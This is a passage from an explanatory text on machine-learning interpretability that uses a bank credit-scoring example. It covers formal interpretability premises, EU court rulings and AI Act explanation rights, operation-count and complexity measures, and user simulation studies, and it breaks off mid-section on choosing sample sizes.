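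The two sides disagree partly about what the word "understandable" means. Both can accept that the bank's model has three inputs regardless of who reads it, and that some readers will understand it better than others. Their substantive disagreement is about whether anyone can establish that a model is understandable without testing readers.

Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, offer a way to combine the two views. Their theory starts with the "target entity", which can be an expert, a group of people, an idealised user or another AI system. Whoever applies the theory must state premises about what makes a model interpretable for that entity. The theory turns these premises into mathematical conditions and derives measures of how far a model violates those conditions. They compare this to geometry, where different postulates give different but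 consistent systems.

The user they work out in detail has a fixed vocabulary of concepts, a way of assigning a value to each concept, and limited time or computing power. For such a user, they propose three premises:

1. The model and the user mean the same thing by each concept.
2. The concepts settle the output, so that changing anything else about the case makes no difference.
3. The model combines concepts only in ways that the user can work through. A rule with a thousand conditions would fail, even if each condition were clear.

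To make the first premise precise, Barbiero and colleagues compare the direction of changes and ignore their size, because units are arbitrary. Let c_user(z) be how strongly a concept applies to case z according to the user, and c_model(z) the same according to the model. Whenever a change g raises the user's value, it must raise the model's value too:

if c_user(z) < c_user(g(z)) for every case z, then c_model(z) < c_model(g(z))

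Suppose the applicant counts unpaid phone bills as missed payments, but the bank counts only loan instalments. Another unpaid phone bill raises the applicant's count but not the bank's. The scoring model therefore fails the first premise for this applicant but satisfies it for a loan officer who uses the bank's definition. Each verdict is objective once it is clear whose definition of a missed payment applies.

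This approach gives poor ratings to models that most researchers call transparent. In their comparison of methods, Barbiero and colleagues mark linear models and decision trees as meeting none of the three conditions, because these models rely on the assumption that their inputs match the user's concepts. The assumption may hold for a particular model, such as the bank's, but the type of model doesn't guarantee it. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, by contrast, treat understandable inputs as a property that a logistic regression can have.

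Barbiero and colleagues then distinguish the evaluation questions that need evidence about people from those that don't. Once the premises are fixed, how far a model meets them is a formal property that researchers can prove or measure without a user study. The choice of premises and the way of presenting the model's behaviour depend on the user, so both call for user studies or other evidence about people. A user study can also refute a claim that people can correctly predict what the model will do on new inputs.

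This division seems sensible, but the hardest part is still justifying the premises. Under the theory, a developer can assume either that a loan officer can work through the step from score to probability or that the officer can't, and then correctly derive the consequences. Only evidence about loan officers can show which assumption is true. A developer who offers a formal proof of interpretability should therefore also be able to explain why its premises fit the intended readers.

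### The refused phone contract

Courts also have to choose an audience. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in case C-203/22, is about an operator that refused a customer, identified as CK, a €10-a-month phone contract because of Dun & Bradstreet's credit assessment.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide it. The company went to court, arguing that it did not have to tell her more than it already had, because of a trade secret.

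In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that the company had broken the law because what it told CK did not enable her to understand how her score came about. The company had given her the score and said that certain socio-demographic data about her had been weighted equally. The decision became final, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, rejected CK's application. The city considered that the company had done enough, although the company had told her nothing more since the decision. CK then took the city to the Administrative Court in Vienna.

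The Vienna court noticed a further problem. The information that CK had received suggested that her credit standing was very good, whereas the actual profiling had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month. The court appointed an expert to say what the company should disclose. The expert's minimum list was:

- the personal data that the company had turned into factors, such as date of birth, address and sex
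- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that CK had received for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check all this. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required.

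On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people in CK's position have a genuine right to an explanation of how the automated mechanism worked and of its result. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. The company cannot avoid its duty to explain by saying that the operations are complex. It must also explain how the actual profiling arrived at its result, because that result differed from what it had told CK.

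The Court based this conclusion on the purpose of the right. The GDPR lets people give their view of an automated decision and contest it, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons. The expert's list would suit someone who can recalculate a score, but the Court was concerned with customers who want to object to theirs. The Court suggested that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result.

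To give such an explanation, the bank might tell the applicant, "You would have been approved with one missed payment instead of two, or with an income of about 59,000." Both parts follow exactly from the formula, and the applicant doesn't have to calculate anything. The applicant can also respond to each part differently. For example, someone who actually missed only one payment can ask the bank to correct its records.

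Disclosing a model can still be useful under the judgment. The Court of Justice of the European Union said in its press release that merely communicating "an algorithm" is not enough, but the judgment itself refers to a complex formula. A bank that printed its two-question tree in plain words could reasonably argue that this was a concise and intelligible explanation, though the Court did not consider such a simple model.

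An explanation that is easy to understand can also be false, as CK's experience suggests. If the bank tells the applicant that one fewer missed payment would have led to approval, the applicant cannot check this without the formula or a chance to run the model. The expert's list was meant to solve that problem. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled out an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, because an authority or court has to weigh trade secrets case by case. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal commentary on the case, calls the duty to show such material to the authority a first step, since consumers still have no right to obtain the scoring logic directly.

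A model may therefore need two explanations. The customer needs a short one they can use to object, and someone with access to the formula has to check that the short one is true.

### Two audiences in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act also distinguishes between deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, and the people affected by a decision. Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions for use. Article 86, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, lets affected people obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

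The leasing federation Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes that AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. If the bank bought its scoring model from a supplier, and the model counts as an AI system under the Act, the supplier could write its instructions for trained bank staff and include the weights, the cut-off and the model's known weaknesses. The bank would still have to explain to a refused applicant what part the score played in the decision and what mattered most in it. Handing over the supplier's instructions would not meet that duty.

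Article 86 covers some decisions that the GDPR right in CK's case does not. The GDPR right concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, whereas Article 86 applies when a deployer bases a decision on a system's output, which can include a loan officer looking at the score and then deciding. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. How much detail is "meaningful" remains open. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation must enable consumers to challenge the decision effectively, which is close to the Court's reasoning about the GDPR.

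In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed many parts of the Act. It did not change the wording of Articles 13 and 86, but it postponed Article 13. That article will apply from 2 December 2027 to credit scoring and the other sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

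Article 86 is not among the postponed provisions, so it still applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. But an applicant may find it hard to use before December 2027, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until then. The European Union also exempted operators of high-risk systems already on the market by then, unless their design later changes significantly. If the bank's model falls under that exemption, the bank might not owe the applicant an explanation under Article 86 even in 2028. For a fully automated refusal, the GDPR right that CK relied on is probably the safer basis for a request.

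## Measuring how much work the model demands of a reader

A loan officer who has five minutes to explain a refusal needs a model that takes less than five minutes to work through. How long that takes depends on how much of the model the officer has to read. Lipton suggested two subtypes of simulatability, one based on the model's total size and the other on the work needed for a single prediction, and the two can differ greatly.

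### The size of a tree and the length of a path

Suppose the bank uses a full binary tree of depth 10. It has one question at the top, two on the next level, then four, doubling down to 512, which makes 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 questions. Each applicant answers only 10 of them. At ten seconds a question, the loan officer can check one refusal in under two minutes, but an auditor reading every question needs almost three hours.

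A linear model or an ordinary neural network uses every weight in every prediction. A decision tree uses only one path, so a developer has to decide whether to keep the whole tree small or the paths short. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, find it hard to imagine that anyone would consider a tree with 5,000 nodes as interpretable as one with 5, but they say it is unclear whether reducing the number of nodes or the average path length is more urgent. There may be no general answer. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, describe an experiment that used people's performance to choose between trees, in which the measure that ended up small varied between data sets. For the bank, the choice probably depends on the reader's task, since the officer needs short paths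 and the auditor needs few nodes.

### Counting operations

Slack and colleagues measured the work of a single prediction by its operation count, which is the number of elementary steps a model performs to turn one input into an output. They obtained it as follows:

1. They trained a model with scikit-learn, a standard Python library.
2. They rewrote the model's prediction procedure in plain Python, because the library leaves much of the work to faster code in other languages.
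3. They ran the procedure on one input under a tracer, a program that inspects every instruction as Python carries it out.
4. They added up the arithmetic operations and the Boolean ones, which give true or false as their result. Reading a value from memory counted as arithmetic.

Each question in a decision tree costs three operations: one to read a value, one to check whether the path ends here, and one to choose a branch. In their example, an input whose path ends at depth 5 takes 17 operations (6 arithmetic and 11 Boolean), and one whose path ends at depth 10 takes 32 (11 and 21). Both totals fit a simple formula, where d is the depth at which the path ends:

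operations = 3d + 2

The two extra operations are presumably the final check and the reading of the result. By this formula, the bank's tree with 1,023 questions requires 32 operations per applicant. A tree with ten questions, one below the other, would require the same number for an applicant who reaches the bottom. The operation count therefore measures the officer's work but is of almost no use to the auditor.

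The same idea works for other types of model. To do it by hand, let each multiplication, addition, division, power and comparison count as one operation, and let reading a number cost nothing. A logistic regression with five inputs then takes 15 operations:

- 5 multiplications of an input by its weight
- 5 additions, four to add up the products and one to add the constant
- 4 operations to turn the total into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−total)): multiply by −1, raise e to that power, add 1 and divide
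- 1 comparison of the probability with the cut-off

A very small neural network might have two inputs, three hidden units and one output unit. Each hidden unit needs 2 multiplications, 2 additions and a comparison with zero, which makes 15 operations for all three. The output unit is a logistic regression with three inputs, so it needs 11, for a total of 26.

| Model | Operations for one prediction, by the simple rule |
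|---|---|
| Decision tree, path of depth 5 | 5 |
| Decision tree, path of depth 10 | 10 |
| Logistic regression, five inputs | 15 |
| Network, two inputs, one hidden layer of three units | 26 |
| The same network with a second hidden layer of three units | 47 |

A path of depth 10 takes 10 operations by this rule and 32 by Slack and colleagues' rule, so a count means little unless the developer defines an operation. The count also depends on how someone writes the calculation. If the cut-off is 50%, the probability exceeds it exactly when the total is above zero, so a reader who only wants the decision can compare the total with zero and skip the probability. This reduces the logistic regression from 15 operations to 11.

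### Whether the count predicts how people do

Slack and colleagues then tested whether people take longer and make more mistakes as the operation count rises. They recruited 1,000 people through the survey platform Prolific and analysed the responses of the 930 who solved a simple addition problem and said they had fully tried. Each participant worked with a tree, a logistic regression and a neural network, in random order. The models had two to five inputs, named with letters, and were trained on synthetic data so that nobody could rely on background knowledge. Participants saw the tree as a diagram. For the other two models, they got a worksheet with boxes for the intermediate results, which they could fill in using only arithmetic and a calculator.

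Participants first worked out the model's yes-or-no output for a given input. Then one value in the input changed slightly, and they had to give the new output. They could see their earlier figures but had no boxes for a second calculation. Guessing would be right half the time on each task.

| Participants who were correct, out of 930 | Tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
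| On the given input | 717 (77%) | 592 (64%) | 556 (60%) |
| After the small change | 719 (77%) | 579 (62%) | 499 (54%) |
| On both | 594 (64%) | 425 (46%) | 337 (36%) |

Slack and colleagues call a model locally interpretable if people can do both tasks. They conclude that the trees and logistic regressions were locally interpretable and the networks were not, because people did no better than chance on the networks after the change. The result for the networks depends on a strict correction for the 28 statistical tests they considered. The corrected p-value is 0.78, but the uncorrected value would be about 0.03, which many researchers would accept as weak evidence that people did slightly better than guessing. The difference hardly matters in practice, because 54% is close to chance.

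However, the standard for passing is low. Doing better than chance shows only that some people can run the model, while a bank would want nearly all of its loan officers to be able to. If everyone who couldn't do the first task guessed, and half of them guessed right, then only about 54% of the participants could run the tree, 27% the logistic regression and 20% the network. These figures are rough, because a person can also follow the method but make an arithmetic mistake. Still, a claim that "people can simulate this model" should include the share of people who did.

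Participants took longer as the operation count rose, most clearly on the first task. Some spent more than 30 minutes on a neural network, and Slack and colleagues suspect they kept going because they feared losing their $3.50 pay. People were much faster on the second task, which suggests they reasoned from their earlier figures instead of running the whole model again.

The evidence on accuracy is weaker than the paper's abstract implies. For trees, accuracy clearly fell as the count rose, but Slack and colleagues found no clear trend for logistic regressions or networks. They suggest this may be because the counts for those models covered a narrower range, or because some people did not understand the worksheets at all.

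Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, so Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with models of more than 100 operations. But only networks were that large. A tree would need a path of 33 questions to reach 101 operations, and participants saw no tree that deep, partly because it might not have fitted on the screen. The operation counts for logistic regressions and networks also did not overlap. Participants may therefore have failed because there were too many steps, or because of something particular to networks, such as having to carry three results from one layer into the next. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving people a long chain of yes-or-no questions and a small network with the same number of operations.

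The size of the networks is also uncertain. Slack and colleagues describe them as having one hidden layer of three units, but the worksheet they print has two such layers. For a model with two inputs, the simple rule above gives 26 operations with one layer and 47 with two. A count above 100 is best taken as a warning that a model may be too long to work through, and a model below 100 still needs a test with its intended readers.

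### Which kinds of complexity cost people time

An operation count treats all steps as equally hard. In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied which kinds of complexity slow people down in decision sets, which are collections of independent if-then rules. They recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, 150 for each of six experiments. They excluded more than half, nearly all for failing the practice questions, which left 367.

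Participants read rules about which meals or medicines suit various aliens, a subject nobody has prior beliefs about. They then worked out a recommendation, checked a suggested one, or decided whether changing one input would affect whether the suggestion was right. The versions of the rules differed in length, in how often the relevant inputs appeared, and in the number of new concepts. A concept here is a combination of conditions that the rules use repeatedly. In a bank's rules, for example, "reliable applicant" could mean an income of at least 30,000 and no more than one missed payment.

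| Added to the rules | Extra time, medicines | Extra time, meals |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 seconds | 1.0 second |
| One more term in each rule's output | 2.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| One more concept | 6.0 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| One more repetition of the relevant inputs | No significant effect | No significant effect |

The effect of concepts was statistically significant for both meals and medicines, while the effects of length were significant for only one. Lage and colleagues write that this was meals, but the p-values they report are far smaller for medicines, so they may have swapped the two.

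None of these additions had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to prioritize accuracy over speed, and they think this is why complexity slowed participants down instead of causing more mistakes. The exclusions may also have contributed, since everyone who remained had answered a full set of practice questions correctly. The finding therefore applies to people who have some aptitude for logic and can take as long as they need. A loan officer with five minutes might well make the mistakes that these participants avoided by taking longer.

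Participants in Lage and colleagues' study took 8 to 13 seconds longer when a concept had a name and a line of its own than when the rules spelled out its conditions each time. Lage and colleagues had expected naming to help, because it makes the rules shorter. They suggest that the extra lines made the rules harder to scan, or that people prefer one long line to two short ones. Counting operations could easily rank the named version as less work, because a program can work out the concept once and reuse the result.

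*People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) argues that a model's simplicity should be cognitive rather than computational. It treats concepts as the building blocks of people's mental models, so it measures simplicity in concepts rather than arbitrary features. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the alien experiments, where adding concepts increased participants' work the most, because those concepts were new to them. A loan officer, by contrast, already knows what a missed payment is. Lage and colleagues leave open whether familiar concepts would add less work.

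### Simpler measures and proposed limits

A developer can also just report how large a model is. The usual measures are the number of non-zero weights in a linear model, nodes in a tree, or rules in a rule set. They are easy to calculate and useful for comparing models of the same type. For example, lasso regression trains linear models in a way that sets many of the weights to exactly zero. If it left 20 of 5,000 weights non-zero, a person taking ten seconds per multiplication could do the multiplications for one prediction in just over three minutes, compared with almost 14 hours for the full model.

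The master's thesis *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (Honegger, 2018) suggests that a person of normal cognition can simulate a linear regression with at most two variables, or a decision tree with a maximum depth of 2 and four end points. By Slack and colleagues' rule, a path of depth 2 takes 8 operations, less than a tenth of the limit they suggest.

The two limits are so far apart mainly because they concern different abilities. Honegger requires a person to grasp the whole model at once, and bases the limit on the small capacity of short-term memory. Slack and colleagues' participants had their figures in front of them and only had to work through the steps. Honegger's limit would exclude the bank's three-input scoring model, even though a loan officer can run it with a pocket calculator. The limit may suit what an officer can keep in mind while talking with a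 customer, but Honegger did not test it on anyone.

None of these measures allows a fair comparison between types of model. A full tree of depth 3 has 15 nodes (7 questions and 8 end points), and one prediction takes three comparisons. A linear model with 15 non-zero weights has the same "size", but one prediction takes 15 multiplications and 15 additions. An auditor might still find the linear model easier to read as a whole, because each weight has the same effect in every case, whereas the effect of a question in a tree depends on the answers above it. Billa and colleagues, who counted weights and nodes in their benchmark, say that interpretability cannot be compared directly across such different classes of model in a consistent and objective way.

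Operation counts treat all steps as equal, but multiplying −218 by 0.2 is harder for most people than checking whether −218 is below −80. A fair comparison would need to weight the two kinds of step by difficulty, and user studies have not established those weights. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) notes that some of these studies found linear models more helpful and others found rules more helpful.

The same paper offers a different way to compare them. It introduces CoXAM, a computer model of a person who uses either weights or rules to work out an AI system's output. CoXAM accounts for limited memory and randomness in people's decisions, and it predicts both their answers and how long they take. It matched participants' answers better than the simpler stand-ins the researchers tried, such as a decision tree and a linear regression. Seconds of a reader's time would be a better common unit than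 operations, but user studies are still needed to check the predictions for each new kind of task.

Until there is an accepted unit, a developer can report the size of the whole model and the work of one prediction separately, and say what kind of step is being counted. For example, "63 questions in all, at most six for any applicant" gives the total for an auditor reviewing the whole model and the maximum for a loan officer checking one decision.

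### How hard a model is for a computer to explain

Complexity theory avoids the problem of units by measuring how quickly a computer can answer questions about a model. Barceló and colleagues call these questions explainability queries. Each query is about a model and an input, and the answer is yes, no or a number. In their setting, an input is a set of yes-or-no facts, some of which may be unknown.

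The bank's two-question tree can illustrate their four queries. The applicant who earns 42,000 and missed two payments has an income of at least 30,000 (yes) and more than one missed payment (yes), so the tree's output is a refusal.

- **Minimum change:** can changing at most k inputs reverse the output? It can with k = 1, since one missed payment or fewer would lead to approval.
- **Minimum sufficient reason:** is there a set of at most k inputs that settles the output, whatever the others are? There is with k = 1, because more than one missed payment leads to refusal at any income.
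- **Checking a sufficient reason:** does a particular set of inputs settle the output? The applicant's income alone does not.
- **Counting completions:** if some inputs are unknown, how many ways of filling them in lead to approval? If the bank knows only that the income is high enough, one of the two ways does.

In the table below, "quick" means that computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The other entries are classes of problems for which no quick method exists, under standard assumptions. Of these, Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete and coNP-complete ones, and researchers believe that #P-complete problems, which involve counting, are harder still.

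| Query | Decision trees | Linear models | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | Quick | Quick | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | Quick | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | Quick | Quick | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | Quick | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Networks are harder than trees on every query, and harder than linear models on all but counting. Whether trees or linear models are harder depends on the query. Finding a minimum sufficient reason is easier in a linear model, because a program only has to rank the inputs by how much they support the output and keep the top ones. A tree has no such ranking, because an input can matter on one branch and not on another. Counting is easier in a tree, where a program can start from the end points and add up the approvals branch by branch. In a linear model, it has to count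 all the combinations of weights whose sum passes the cut-off, which can be enormously many.

The linear model's disadvantage in counting is smaller than the table suggests. Barceló and colleagues show that counting is manageable if the weights are small whole numbers, and that a program can otherwise still find a good approximation quickly. Neither is true of networks. Barceló and colleagues also prove that minimum change is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, given a further assumption of complexity theory and a limit on the number of digits in the weights.

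Bassan and colleagues proved that finding a minimum change and checking a sufficient reason are hard for an ensemble of just two linear models. Their proof for minimum sufficient reasons needs five linear models, while counting is hard even for one. The proof for two models starts from a classic hard problem, which asks whether some of the numbers on a list add up to exactly a given target. One linear model can test whether a sum is at least the target and another whether it is at most the target, so together they can test for an exact match.

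Bassan and colleagues show that shrinking the individual models does not help in general, since explaining an ensemble of many tiny models is still intractable. If explanations have to be quick to compute, they advise using a few deep trees instead of many shallow ones. This may help a computer more than a loan officer, who would have to follow a longer path through each tree.

These theorems do not account for the reader's abilities or knowledge. A computer can quickly run any of these models on one input, even a large network, so the table does not help decide whether a person could do it by hand. The theorems also do not depend on whether the inputs mean anything to anyone. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They do not present their notion as definitive, and they note that most definitions of interpretability relate to people in a subjective way.

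In additive models, which add up one curve per input, the computer's difficulty can differ greatly from the reader's. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) found in *Additive Models Explained* that the computer's difficulty depends on what values the inputs can take. If the bank records income in a few fixed bands, minimum change is quick to compute. If income can be any number, minimum change is still quick to compute when the curves are splines, which are made of smooth pieces joined together, but it is NP-complete when a neural network produces each curve. A loan officer who reads values off printed curves does the same work with either kind of curve, and may not be able to tell them apart.

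## Testing whether people can predict what the model will do

A low operation count suggests that people could work through a model, but it isn't evidence that anyone understands it. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, criticised researchers who simply declared a type of model interpretable and then optimised models of that type. They thought such claims relied on "you'll know it when you see it", and proposed experiments with people to test interpretability.

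Two of these experiments are simulation tests. In forward simulation, a person gets an input and an explanation and has to predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person also gets the output and has to say what would need to change for the model to give a different one. The correct answer is what the model does, even if its output is wrong. The explanation can be the model itself, such as a printed decision tree, or a post-hoc explanation of a black box.

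These tests changed the meaning of simulatability. Lipton uses the word for a property of the model, which someone can judge by looking at how much calculation a person would have to work through. Many researchers now use it for a test score, the share of a model's outputs that people predict correctly. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), for example, defines it as the degree to which a person can correctly predict a model's outputs when given its explanations. A supplier who calls a neural network with a million parameters "simulatable" may therefore mean only that people predicted its outputs fairly well.

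### Why predicting is weaker than calculating

People can predict a black box's outputs from experience. If the bank kept its scoring model secret, a loan officer who had seen a thousand of its decisions might predict nine in ten of the next ones without knowing any of its weights.

In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020), participants saw 16 examples of a neural network's outputs, with no explanations. They then predicted its outputs for new cases without having worked through the network's calculations. They were right about 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

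Someone who predicts a model's outputs well may not know its rule. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, asked 200 people to predict how a simulated AI would sort curves into two classes. Each curve varied randomly, with a peak (class A) or valley (class B) added in one stretch. Shading on the curve served as the explanation. For 51 participants the shading always marked the right stretch, and 23 of them predicted at least 16 of the 20 test curves correctly. Only 12 of those 23 could then name peaks and valleys as the pattern. Nine described a wrong pattern and two reported none. Baer and colleagues point out that some of these 11 may have known the rule but found it hard to put into words. Still, a high score doesn't establish that a person could state the rule, let alone carry out the calculation.

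Whether good predictions are enough depends on the reader's task. They are enough for a loan officer who wants to warn customers about a likely refusal, but not for an auditor. If the model refused everyone from one small village, where 1% of applicants live, an auditor who had never noticed this could still predict about 99% of its decisions.

### How a simulation test works

Hase and Bansal's forward test has five steps:

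1. **Learning phase.** Participants study 16 cases, each with the true answer and the model's output.
2. **First predictions.** They predict the model's output for 16 or 32 new cases, without looking back at the examples.
3. **Explanations.** They study the same 16 examples again, this time with an explanation of each output.
4. **Second predictions.** They predict the outputs for the same new cases as before.
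5. **Difference.** The researcher subtracts the first accuracy from the second.

If a loan officer predicts 20 of 32 decisions correctly in the first round (62.5%) and 24 in the second (75%), the measured effect of the explanations is 12.5 percentage points.

Their counterfactual test has no learning phase. Participants see a case, its true answer, the model's output and an altered version of the case, and predict the output for the altered version. For example, they might see that the bank's scoring model refused the applicant with two missed payments, and predict what it would do if the applicant had missed only one. In the second round, participants answer the same questions after seeing an explanation of the original output. The researcher again takes the difference in accuracy between the two rounds.

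Doshi-Velez and Kim's version is harder, because participants have to find the change themselves. Hase and Bansal replaced it with a prediction task, which is easier to run at scale. *Rules or Weights?* kept closer to the original. Its participants changed one attribute of a case, and succeeded if this reversed the AI's output. On a model that rated wines, 43.6% of attempts succeeded among people who had learned from weights, and 26.8% among people who had learned from rules. These figures are lower than the 70% in Hase and Bansal's forward test, but the two aren't comparable, because guessing succeeds half the time in the forward test and less often when participants have to find the change. Reports of counterfactual scores should therefore say which task was used.

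Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement between rounds to the explanations. But participants also study the examples again in the forward test, and in both tests they answer the same questions twice. The second score might therefore rise with practice or fall with tiredness. A control group that completed both rounds without explanations would show how large these effects are.

Researchers now use the same before-and-after design on language models' explanations of themselves, as in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026).

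### Four controls against misleading scores

Hase and Bansal's experiment was the first to combine four controls, each of which prevents a particular way of scoring well without understanding the model.

They kept the explained cases separate from the test cases, because an explanation often reveals the output. Some methods print the model's predicted probability, so a participant who sees the explanation of a test case can read off the answer. In *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), participants predicted how a model would classify areas of forest, and some of them learned from bars that showed how strongly each attribute pushed the output one way or the other. When the bars were on screen during the test, these participants could add them up, and they were right 94.7% of the time. Without the bars, the same people scored 56.6%, slightly below the 58.0% of a group that had never seen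 any explanations.

An explanation can stay on screen while participants predict the model's output, as long as it doesn't reveal that output. In Baer and colleagues' test, shading marked the part of the curve to look at, but not whether that part was a peak or a valley. In the counterfactual test, participants see an explanation of the original case and predict the output for an altered version.

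The baseline without explanations keeps researchers from crediting explanations with what people learn from examples. If the same people score 70% before seeing explanations and 72% after, their score has risen by only two percentage points.

Requiring participants to answer every item keeps narrow explanations from looking better than they are. Suppose an explanation is the rule "the bank refuses anyone with more than six missed payments", which covers 2 of 20 test applicants. A participant who may skip questions can answer only those two and score 100%. A participant who must answer all 20 and guesses the other 18 has an expected score of 11 out of 20, or 55%.

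Hase and Bansal also balanced the test items between cases the model gets right and cases it gets wrong. Otherwise participants can do well by giving the true answer and ignoring the model. Suppose the bank's model correctly predicts whether 90% of applicants will repay, and a participant who knows nothing about the model is a perfect judge of borrowers:

| Test items | Matches where the model is right | Matches where the model is wrong | Score |
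|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ordinary cases | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% |
| 100 balanced cases | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 50% |

The participant's 90% has nothing to do with understanding the model, and balancing reduces it to the level of guessing. Real participants are less perceptive, but the same thing happens to them. Let a be the share of test items on which the model is right, and t the share on which the participant knows the true answer. For a yes-or-no output, if the two make their mistakes independently, then:

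score = a × t + (1 − a) × (1 − t)

A participant who is right about 80% of borrowers would score 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% on the ordinary cases. With a = 0.5, the score is 50% for any value of t.

The formula fails if people and the model get the same cases wrong. Both might misclassify a sarcastic film review, for example, and the participant would then match the model's mistake without knowing anything about the model. Balancing can't remove this advantage, but the advantage should raise the first and second scores by similar amounts, so subtracting one from the other largely cancels it.

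Hase and Bansal also balanced the outputs, so that someone who always answered "yes" would score 50%. In the counterfactual test, each altered case had a 50% chance of keeping its original output.

A balanced test, with equal numbers of cases the model gets right and wrong, contains far more of the model's mistakes than a loan officer would see at work. The researcher can therefore report accuracy separately for the two kinds of case. If an officer correctly predicts 80% of outputs where the model is right and 60% where it is wrong, the balanced score is 70%. With a model that is 90% accurate, the same officer would correctly predict 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 60% = 78% of everyday decisions.

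Not all later studies balanced their items. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) tested people on beer reviews and news articles chosen so that every model was 80% to 90% accurate on them. A participant who simply categorised every text correctly would have matched each model's predictions 80% to 90% of the time.

Testing people on an unfamiliar subject, like the aliens in Lage and colleagues' experiments, also keeps them from relying on what they already know. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) used bird species for some of its tests of image classifiers and hid the names of the classes.

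### What Hase and Bansal found

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates in person. All of the students had taken a course in computer science or statistics and were trained for the task. They gave 2,166 responses about two kinds of neural network. One judged whether an excerpt from a film review was positive, and the other used a table of personal data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

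The study compared five kinds of explanation. LIME fits a simple linear model to the black box's outputs for inputs similar to the one being explained, and shows the linear model's weights. A prototype model classifies an input by finding the most similar case in a set of representative cases, and shows that case as the reason. Anchor gives an if-then rule that usually holds for similar inputs. The decision boundary method shows a series of edits to the input that reverses the model's output. The composite explanation combined all four.

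The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the margin of a 95% confidence interval. The first two columns of figures combine forward and counterfactual tests, and the last two combine text and tabular data.

| Explanation | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.99 ± 9.58 | **11.25 ± 8.83** | 5.70 ± 9.05 | 5.25 ± 10.59 |
| Anchor | 1.71 ± 9.43 | 5.01 ± 8.58 | 0.86 ± 10.48 | 5.66 ± 7.91 |
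| Prototype | 3.68 ± 9.67 | 1.68 ± 10.07 | −2.64 ± 9.59 | **9.53 ± 8.55** |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | 5.27 ± 10.08 | −0.92 ± 11.87 | 2.48 ± 11.62 |
| Composite | 3.80 ± 11.09 | 0.33 ± 10.30 | −2.07 ± 8.51 | 7.36 ± 9.38 |

Only the two results in bold are distinguishable from zero. LIME helped people predict the income model's output, and prototypes helped in the counterfactual tests. Even these two results may be due to chance, because about one of the 20 comparisons would be expected to come out significant at the usual 5% level if no explanation had any effect. A strict correction would require a p-value below 0.0025, and these two have p-values of 0.014 and 0.032.

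The other 18 results don't show that the explanations were useless. The composite explanation's gain in the counterfactual tests was 7.36 points, with an interval from a loss of 2 points to a gain of almost 17. Hase and Bansal advise caution because the intervals are so wide.

Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, whether each explanation showed them why the system "thought what it did". In the counterfactual tests, these ratings did not predict whether a participant answered correctly. For the film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. Developers who only ask people to rate an explanation therefore learn little about whether it helps them predict the model.

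### How many people to test

Baer and colleagues explain how they chose their sample size. The calculation needs two numbers: the smallest difference worth detecting (d) and how much participants' scores vary (the standard deviation, s). To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two groups, with a one-sided test at the 5% level, each group needs about this many people:

n = 2 × (1.645 + 0.842)² × s² / d² ≈ 12.4 × s² / d²

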